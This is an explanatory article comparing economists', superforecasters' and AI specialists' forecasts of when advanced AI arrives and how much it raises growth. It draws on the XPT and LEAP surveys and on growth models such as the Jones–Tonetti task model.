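# Why economists and generalist forecasters expected advanced AI later than AI specialists did

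## The two groups and what they were forecasting

In the early 2020s, researchers ran surveys and forecasting tournaments that asked when artificial intelligence (AI) would match people at most kinds of work, and how it would affect the economy. AI specialists, meaning people who research AI, build it or make policy for it, tended to expect AI to reach that level sooner than most academic economists and most "superforecasters", people with proven records of accuracy on questions about world affairs. The economists and superforecasters also tended to expect smaller long-run economic effects than the specialists did, especially if AI advanced rapidly. By 2026 much of the disagreement about the technology had disappeared, and the typical forecast of American economic growth up to 2030 was the same in all three groups.

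### The forecasters

The economists on these panels are mostly working academics, and few of them are famous. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 43 study growth and technological change, 24 study AI, and only two came from the pool of well-known names such as Nobel laureates. About 37% had published in one of the discipline's top five journals. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, they appear as "leading economists", which is a little generous. (The institute, a non-profit, organises many of the panels that put economists, superforecasters and AI specialists side by side.)

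The team contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Economists willing to spend that long on questions about AI probably take the subject more seriously than those who didn't take part. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers for experience and continent but not for interest in the topic, so the profession at large may well be more sceptical than the economists who took part.

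A second group of economists sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys every month. It began with 68 economists, 54 of them professors, alongside 60 superforecasters.

The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011. As *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes it, entrants gave probabilities for more than 200 questions about such things as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The organisers scored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the squaring penalises confident mistakes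 heavily. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used pooling methods that put daily forecasts on the right side of 50/50 86.2% of the time.

According to Karger and colleagues, most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of the IARPA tournament, and the rest by being highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Good Judgment says the site's top performers can compete to join its professionals. Luck does not seem to explain the results, since the tournament's best forecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next.

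AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead beat ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but notes that this might not hold for a different kind of question. It also ranks past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the things associated with good forecasting. A record on oil prices and elections is real evidence of judgment, but those forecasts looked only months ahead, while many AI questions run to 2040 or 2050. Nobody has a proven record at that range, including AI researchers, whose expertise is in building AI systems rather than predicting them.

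The specialists are the hardest group to define, because each study uses the label differently. Karger and colleagues' "AI experts" are 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes, with no separate group of academic computer scientists. LEAP's "experts" include computer scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists, so a LEAP result that compares superforecasters with experts counts the economists as experts. At LEAP's launch, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The main earlier source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in several fields, including AI, nuclear war, climate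 change and pandemics.

### Dates, probabilities and conditions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Timelines take several forms, and people often misread one as another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, gives an example of each form.

A forecaster's median year is the year by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached. The typical LEAP expert gave 2030 as the median year for an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The same person may also think it quite possible that this happens in 2027 or 2036.

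To give a probability by a date, a forecaster estimates how likely an event is to happen by a fixed year. For example, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists.

A conditional forecast estimates one thing on the assumption that another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts the ordinary question "Will the Democrats win the next election?" with the conditional question "if they win, how does that change the chance of a stock market crash?" LEAP asked its panellists to assume that the majority verdict on human-level AI comes before 2100 and to forecast the year. The experts' median answer was 2050.

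That last figure is conditional on an event with an 80% chance of happening, so it does not mean that experts expect human-level AI by 2050. A 50% conditional chance by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065 (the experts' 75% point). Leaving out the condition can therefore shift the timeline by several years. This calculation is rough, since medians across a panel do not multiply as neatly as one person's probabilities do.

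The forecasters were predicting what a panel would say, because somebody has to decide whether a vague milestone has been reached. This is not quite the same as predicting the milestone itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error in its *Introducing LEAP* about a question framed this way.

### What AI can do, how far it spreads, what it changes

"When will powerful AI arrive?" runs together at least three questions: what AI will be able to do, how fast firms and households will take it up, and what it will then do to output and jobs. (Karger and colleagues also count three, but they treat spread and economic effect as one question and make policy the last. Policy plays little part in the lag, and the spread of technology plays a large one.)

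LEAP's questions show the difference. Whether AI can solve research-level mathematics problems is a question about capability. The share of American rideshare trips in driverless cars, which was 0.27% at the end of 2024, also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology after it exists. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, depends on capability, diffusion and many other factors.

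AI can be capable of a task without being widely used for it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of medical scans, which AI reads more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to use it still has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurance codes. Even complete adoption can have little effect on the economy. Copywriters make up roughly 0.17% of the American workforce, so a machine that wrote all the country's marketing copy would barely change total output.

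An example with three imaginary forecasters shows why the distinction matters for explaining the lag. All three expect 2% growth if AI progress is slow.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 6% | 4.0% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |
| C | 50% | 3% | 2.5% |

B and C give almost the same sceptical forecast for different reasons, which a survey that asked only for the average would not reveal. B doubts the technology but agrees with A about the economics. C expects the same technology as A but doubts that it will do much for growth. Evidence that AI is improving quickly should therefore change B's forecast a lot and C's hardly at all.

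Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of its economic effects. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, asked for the probability of each, and then asked for economic forecasts under each. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract. The instructions told respondents that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, which regulation or social norms might delay. The scenarios don't fully separate the two, though, because a capability counted as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, and cost and reliability do much to determine whether people adopt it.

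### The milestones and the economists' terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. Every survey defines it differently, and the wording can change the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition for LEAP in 2026. The system must be on sale, and it must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Karger and colleagues use a looser definition, in which AI outperforms the vast majority of current workers, especially white-collar ones.

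Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. People often test for it by checking whether economic growth has jumped. AGI need not be transformative if institutions are slow to use it. An AI well short of AGI could in principle be transformative if it were very good at the right tasks, such as scientific research.

Explosive growth means economic growth about ten times faster than today's, or around 20 to 30% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the historical trend for world output at 2.07% a year, which doubles the economy in about 34 years. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, which would double the economy in about two years and eight months. In the paper's scenario based on the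 work of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, AI raises growth to only 2.19%, which shortens the doubling time to 32 years.

Someone who forecasts ordinary rather than explosive economic growth may still expect AI to change the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has said he mainly expects growth of 5% a year until everybody dies.

Economists often put their forecasts in terms of total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth in output that more labour and more capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain. If a bakery turns out more bread with the same ovens and the same bakers working the same hours, its TFP has risen. For a whole economy, the standard calculation is

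TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth).

Suppose output and capital each grow by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.33%. Small changes in TFP growth matter a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that economists associate the computer boom of the late 1990s with a rise of just 0.6 percentage points in TFP growth.

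Superforecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar to the present one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster collects 50 technologies that people once called revolutionary and finds that five of them sped up economic growth. The base rate is 10%, and the forecast for AI starts there, before any adjustment for what is special about AI. The hard part is choosing the reference class. Someone who compares AI with the arrival of farming and of industry will start from a much higher number.

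### Explaining a late forecast

There are several possible explanations for the later forecasts. Economists may have reasoned from growth theory, in which the slowest tasks hold back all the others. Both groups may have been thinking of earlier false alarms about automation, the decades electricity took to spread, or the many technologies that disappointed their promoters. They may have spent less time with the newest models and the arguments for short timelines, or had professional incentives to be cautious. They may also have pictured a different milestone than the specialists did, or trusted measurements of real work more than benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks developers use to score AI systems.

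A later forecast is not necessarily wrong, since the specialists could have been too early. People who expect AGI later also do not always expect less of AI in the near term. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast a single year's progress about as accurately as people who expected it later. Some of the later group may have thought that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts for the following 18 months were too slow, with superforecasters among the slowest.

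Explaining why someone held a belief is also different from judging whether it was justified. An economist in 2022 might have predicted 2% growth mainly because colleagues would have laughed at 10%. Fear of ridicule explains that forecast but is no reason to believe it, even though growth may turn out to be 2%. A colleague who reached the same number by carefully studying a century of growth data would have had much better grounds for it, but could still be wrong.

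## How far apart the forecasts were, 2022 to 2026

### Superforecasters and AI specialists in 2022

The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, chose Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), to judge whether AGI had arrived. They asked participants how likely he was to affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the forecasts, which participants could revise until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

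| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Both groups thought AGI was likely this century and disagreed mainly about when. The specialists' probability of AGI by 2030 was nine times the superforecasters', and their probability of AGI by 2050 was more than double, but the two groups' probabilities of AGI by 2100 differed by only 12 percentage points.

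But only five AI specialists answered, so one or two more sceptics could have changed the median a lot. Two other results make the 46% look less like a fluke. The wider group of experts, most of whom specialised in other fields, gave almost the same figure for 2050. And in 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes an oddity in that survey, which is that the researchers gave AI about a 25% chance of reaching this level by the early 2030s but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

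The superforecasters weren't perfectly consistent either. They gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world about as much. They also gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would declare AGI by 2050, which would contradict the 13% forecast if both were about the same event. Presumably they thought he would declare AGI well before machines could replace most workers. So the superforecasters' lag behind the specialists looks moderate or very large depending on which answer one uses.

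They gave advanced AI very little chance of arriving by 2030, however the question was worded. They put it at 1% on Bostrom's wording, and their forecasts implied a 3% chance that developers could afford the computing power for transformative AI by then. The 3% figure relies on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power required by comparison with the human brain.

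In the follow-up survey, they gave only a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Compared with their 13% for AGI, this suggests they thought such growth would probably not follow even if AI could do everyone's job.

The XPT figures don't show economists separately. The estimates economists published over the next few years, which Karger and colleagues review, were mostly about how large AI's effects would be, not when it would arrive. Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points, and Anton Korinek modelled an economy with AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. These numbers are hard to compare because Acemoglu estimated the effect of realistic adoption in the near term, while Korinek assumed that AGI already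 existed. The evidence that economists in the early 2020s expected advanced AI later than specialists did is therefore mostly their low estimates of its effects. There is much less direct evidence about when they expected AGI.

### What changed by 2026

LEAP, which began in 2025, has many more specialists than the XPT and a proper group of economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, describes the aim as finding out what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The survey is due to run for three years with the same panellists, which makes it possible to distinguish people changing their minds from different people answering. Panellists also give written reasons for their forecasts. The economists are well established in their field. Of the 68 original economists, 30 came from the 50 top-ranked economics institutions, and the median economist had 2,200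 citations.

After the first three months, the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters mostly agreed with them, and where they didn't, the experts usually expected more progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters again made similar forecasts on most of the questions in the fourth wave, which covered the use of AI in AI research.

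By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, superforecasters' timelines were if anything slightly shorter than the experts'. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach the eight-hour software milestone by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the general public's median was 2037.

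A difference of three years on a forecast this uncertain means very little, but the change since the XPT is large. With the condition removed, superforecasters gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, compared with 20.5% by 2050 in 2022. The experts gave about 40% by 2050, slightly below the 46% given by the five XPT specialists, so nearly all of the change seems to have come from the superforecasters. The comparison is crude because the two surveys had different panellists and judges, and LEAP's "experts" are a more mixed group than the XPT's AI specialists. LEAP's definition of AGI is also demanding, and a harder milestone should have pushed the superforecasters' forecasts later, which makes their shift look more impressive.

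LEAP provides better evidence that forecasters changed their minds, because it asked one question twice. Panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had been nine months earlier. The most common view among superforecasters shifted from AI most likely being a technology of the decade, like credit cards, to it being the technology of the century, like electricity.

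The published results of the eighth wave pool the economists with the other experts, so they don't show when economists alone expect AGI, and the ninth and tenth waves covered AI's risks and benefits instead. The closest evidence is from LEAP's February 2026 wave, which used a short version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist gave a 20% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match the "rapid" scenario. That was slightly higher than the median for computer scientists and for superforecasters, both 15%, and lower than the median for industry and policy specialists, 23%.

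### The 2026 study of economic effects

Karger and colleagues' full study gives the most detailed comparison of what the groups expected for the economy. Besides the 69 economists and 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public took part. All of them answered the same questions about growth, jobs, incomes and inequality. The average probabilities for the three scenarios were close:

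| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI specialists | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Superforecasters were the most cautious, and the public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability. But views varied far more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the AI specialists gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The spread among economists was almost identical.

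The gap between the groups appears in only some of the growth forecasts. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in American GDP. The last column gives LEAP panellists' answers to the same question in February 2026.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
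| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | – | – | 5.5% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

All three expert groups expected the same growth for the rest of this decade, 2.5%, which is barely above the 2.4% average of 2021 to 2025. The economists were still more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Of nine such forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%.

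The survey's design may account for some of the agreement. The page where people entered their forecasts prominently displayed the historical data, and Karger and colleagues think this may have kept answers too close to the past. This would have affected every group, so it can't explain why the groups differ, but it could have made the differences smaller.

The groups' forecasts diverge when they assume rapid progress and look 20 years ahead. The economists forecast annual growth of 3.5%, which would double the economy in about 20 years, while the AI specialists forecast 5.3%, which would double it in a little over 13. All the forecasters were assuming the same level of AI in 2030, so the specialists' greater confidence in the technology can't explain much of this gap. Karger and colleagues' statistical analysis also found that more of the disagreement was about AI's economic effects than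 about the pace of progress.

The AI specialists' median is higher because of the optimistic end of their group. Under rapid progress, the least optimistic quarter of specialists forecast growth of 3.1% or less, nearly the same as the 3.0% or less forecast by the least optimistic quarter of economists. The most optimistic quarter of specialists, however, forecast at least 10%, compared with at least 4.5% for the most optimistic quarter of economists. Many AI specialists share the economists' view of growth, but a substantial minority expect nearly explosive growth, which few economists do.

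LEAP's figures mostly support this. AI specialists and computer scientists again forecast much more growth than economists, but superforecasters were above the economists in one survey and below them in the other. The evidence is therefore reasonably good that economists and superforecasters both expect less growth than AI specialists, but it doesn't show which of the two expects less. A later LEAP question about all advanced economies produced a similar number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July 2026, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and a one in ten chance of 10% or more. These economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades.

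### The heads of the AI companies

AI specialists expected faster change from AI than economists did, but slower change than the people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. When Karger and colleagues asked for unemployment forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress, the median was only 6% for 2030 among economists and 8% for 2050 among AI specialists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts LEAP's slower forecasts with the claim by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is "in sight".

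Such remarks aren't quite comparable with survey medians, because Amodei said what could happen without giving a probability, and an economist whose median is 6% may also think 15% possible. Still, no group in the study came near the most bullish technologists' predictions for jobs or output. The highest median for growth under rapid progress was 5.3%, while some of those technologists have suggested 30%.

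The lag behind company leaders was thus separate from the lag behind specialists, and it lasted longer. Somebody who hears that "AI experts" expect AGI within a few years has probably heard from company leaders or people close to them, since the median LEAP expert expected it decades later.

### Who chose to answer

How much of the convergence is real depends on who took part. Karger and colleagues contacted 54 superforecasters, and 38 of them finished the survey, a response rate of 70%. For AI companies, they sent 1,755 invitations (including some duplicates) from one list of well-funded start-ups alone, but only 30 people from the whole industry finished, a response rate below 2%. The pay of $100 an hour is unlikely to tempt a senior engineer at a leading AI company to spend a working day on a questionnaire, especially an engineer who thinks the next few years will be decisive.

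The researchers reweighted the economists' answers but had too few AI specialists to do the same for them, so the specialists' figures describe the 52 people who answered and may not hold for the whole field. The team recruited the superforecasters through contacts from earlier projects rather than at random, so some had probably thought about AI more than the usual expert on elections and oil prices.

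Metaculus is a forecasting website open to anyone. In July 2026, its forecast for the first general AI system, based on contributions from about 1,900 people, was November 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2036. That is about 20 years earlier than the median of LEAP's experts. Part of the difference is due to the definition, since Metaculus uses its own tests for general AI and doesn't require LEAP's panel to agree that AGI exists. Part is probably also due to who takes part, since people who choose to forecast AI in their free time are likely to think it is coming soon.

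The most likely biases in the 2026 study would make the groups look more alike than they are. The economists who took part are probably more impressed by AI than their colleagues, and the busiest and most bullish company staff were probably the least likely to reply. The bias among company staff could run the other way if those most worried about AI were the most eager to respond. The close match on capabilities between economists and AI specialists could therefore be partly due to who answered. The difference over long-run growth is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in two separate samples and more representative groups would probably have been further apart.

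## Growth theory and the limits set by bottlenecks

Economists expected less long-run growth than AI specialists did, even when both groups assumed the same rapid progress in AI. Growth theory offers a credible reason for the lower forecasts. An economy needs many kinds of work at once. If AI makes some of them nearly free, total output may rise only modestly, because the rest still take time and money. Economists had worked out most of this argument before the forecasting surveys of the early 2020s, though its most detailed version dates from 2026.

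### A century and a half at 2%

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones bases his argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) on this record. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during that time, and none changed the growth rate for long.

Computing is the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects AI to be different. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks what a person in 1970 would have predicted if told how cheap computing was about to become. Many would surely have guessed that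 most workers would be obsolete by now.

Jones suggests that very different inventions have all left growth at 2% because each technology runs out of easy improvements. Once firms have electrified everything, electricity adds little further growth, and the economy needs another great invention just to keep up its pace. AI might then be the invention that keeps growth from falling below 2%. In a podcast interview introduced by McDowell (2026), Jones calls this a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe a United States that never had electricity. The steady rate also describes only the United States in the industrial era. Growth was far slower almost everywhere before the Industrial Revolution, so it has accelerated at least once.

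### Baumol's cost disease and the task model

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Two centuries ago more than 80% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 3% do. Farming became so productive that a few people can feed the country, and Americans spend most of their money on other things. Another tenfold improvement in farming would therefore add little to total output. A nursery teacher can look after about as many children as in 1967, but nurseries must pay wages that compete with those in more productive industries. Child care therefore gets more expensive and absorbs more of people's income, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

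Computers show the same pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms bought vastly more computing power, but its price fell faster than their purchases grew.

Economists turned Baumol's observation into a theory of AI before modern chatbots existed. In the model that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, published in 2019, output comes from a large number of tasks. People do the tasks that machines can't do yet, and capital does the others. Total output is

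Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

X is the amount of each task done, and A is the general level of technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and output depends mostly on the scarce tasks, which economists also call "weak links". When σ is zero, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, just as extra wheels can't make up for a car's missing engine.

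In this model, automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks, leaving fewer for each, and concentrates workers on the remaining tasks, so that each of those gets more labour. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth can stay steady indefinitely. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income levels off at about a third even though the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. An earlier model by Joseph Zeira implied that automation should keep raising both growth and capital's share, which didn't happen in the twentieth century. A large part of the newer model's appeal to economists is that it can reconcile two centuries of automation with steady growth.

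### What happens when half of all work becomes free

A small example shows how strong the effect is. Imagine an economy whose tasks all matter equally and have the same number of workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At that elasticity the formula becomes simple, because ρ is −1:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/X).

At the start X is 1 for every task, so output is also 1. Machines then make a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. X is infinite for those tasks, so they add zero to the average of 1/X. If the displaced workers stay idle, X is still 1 for each remaining task, so the average falls to 1 − s and output rises to 1/(1 − s).

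If the displaced workers instead move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and produces 1/(1 − s) times as much. Output then rises to 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

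Even making half of all work free would raise output at most fourfold. A fourfold rise over 50 years is growth of about 2.8% a year, barely above the median growth forecasts in the 2026 surveys. Over 20 years it is about 7.2% a year, a rate no rich country has sustained for decades.

As s approaches 1, the gains become enormous. If workers move to the remaining tasks, output quadruples each time the share of work left to people halves, so going from 98% to 99% automation multiplies output by as much as going from zero to 50%. At 100% the formula gives infinite output, which means that something absent from the example, such as energy or land, has replaced labour as the limit.

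In the same example, if machines made 90% of tasks free over 50 years, growth would average about 9.6% a year. If they did it in 20 years, growth would average about 26%, which is explosive, although people would still be doing a tenth of all tasks. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise at each stage of automation but don't determine how fast the economy moves between stages, so sceptics who forecast slow growth also have to assume slow automation.

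The gain in output also depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Making some tasks free multiplies output by the inverse of the share of tasks that remain, raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if displaced workers stay idle and 1/(1 − σ) if they move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by only 1.3 in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

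### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have put real data into a model of this kind. In one extreme case, software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, becomes free and unlimited. GDP would then rise by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3.

They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, in unlimited amounts and at no cost, and that this work accounts for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by just under a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the displaced office workers contribute nothing. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a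 gain of about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3. That is still small for a world with unlimited free cognitive work. Retraining lawyers as electricians would also take years.

To fit the model to history, Jones and Tonetti had to choose an elasticity and measure automation. They chose an elasticity of 0.3, based on research into how easily capital replaces labour. A survey of that research put the average at 0.3, and more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, those estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to costs by automating more tasks.

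Measuring automation was harder, and they call their method "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Across American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

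Those numbers fit the history of steady growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, each 1% fall in the share of tasks left to people raises the effective productivity of labour by about 1.43%. An automation rate of 1.7% a year therefore implies growth of 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% they measured. They also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

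The fit depends heavily on the chatbot's output. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate as a check, the minimum gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times.

For the future they add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in research as well as in production, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model under two assumptions:

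| | Automation follows past patterns | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | just over 2% | nearly 10% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | about 3% higher | about 2.4 times as high |
| Later path | growth of 2.5% in 2075 | infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

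If past patterns continue, growth starts to accelerate immediately, but so slowly that income in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. Jones and Tonetti modeled three outcomes, in which machines eventually take over every task, never manage the last 3%, or keep getting closer to full automation without reaching it. The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. In the interview, Jones says that growth may eventually reach 30% a year or more, but that the change would hardly show up for about 75 years.

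The near-term result has been stable across several versions of the paper. In the January 2026 version, which used an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti put income 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. In slides he presented in May, Jones gave 4% and 15% for the same years.

The forecast for the distant future changed more. In the baseline case, growth explodes if Φ, a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, is above 1. Φ was 1.40 in January. By March, a moderate change in the inputs had lowered it to 0.95, which implies that growth climbs gradually towards 19% a year and stays there. With the computer industry's figures, Φ is 2.06.

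An experiment in the January version gives a stronger reason to doubt the slow path to 2040. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that AI gives research productivity a one-time, permanent boost of 25%, the projected gain in income by 2040 rose from 4% to 22%. They acknowledge that 25% is arbitrary and could be too high or too low. By late 2026, AI had proved several famous mathematical conjectures and was doing a growing share of the leading AI companies' research, so a one-time 25% boost no longer looks like a bold assumption for some fields. Mathematics, however, is a small part of the research that raises output.

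### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, used data to examine whether computing and AI were about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. He thought the answer depended mainly on how well information technology can substitute for other inputs.

A typical simulation from his paper appears in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, the workforce is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, plentiful computing can make up for scarce labour. Growth then speeds up even though the pace of innovation stays constant, and capital receives a growing share of income.

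If the economy were on such a path, productivity growth should already be rising and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%. Nordhaus derived six predictions of this kind, and in the 2015 version of his paper the data contradicted four of them. Productivity growth, for example, had been slowing. He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the version published in 2021, interprets this as not before 2100.

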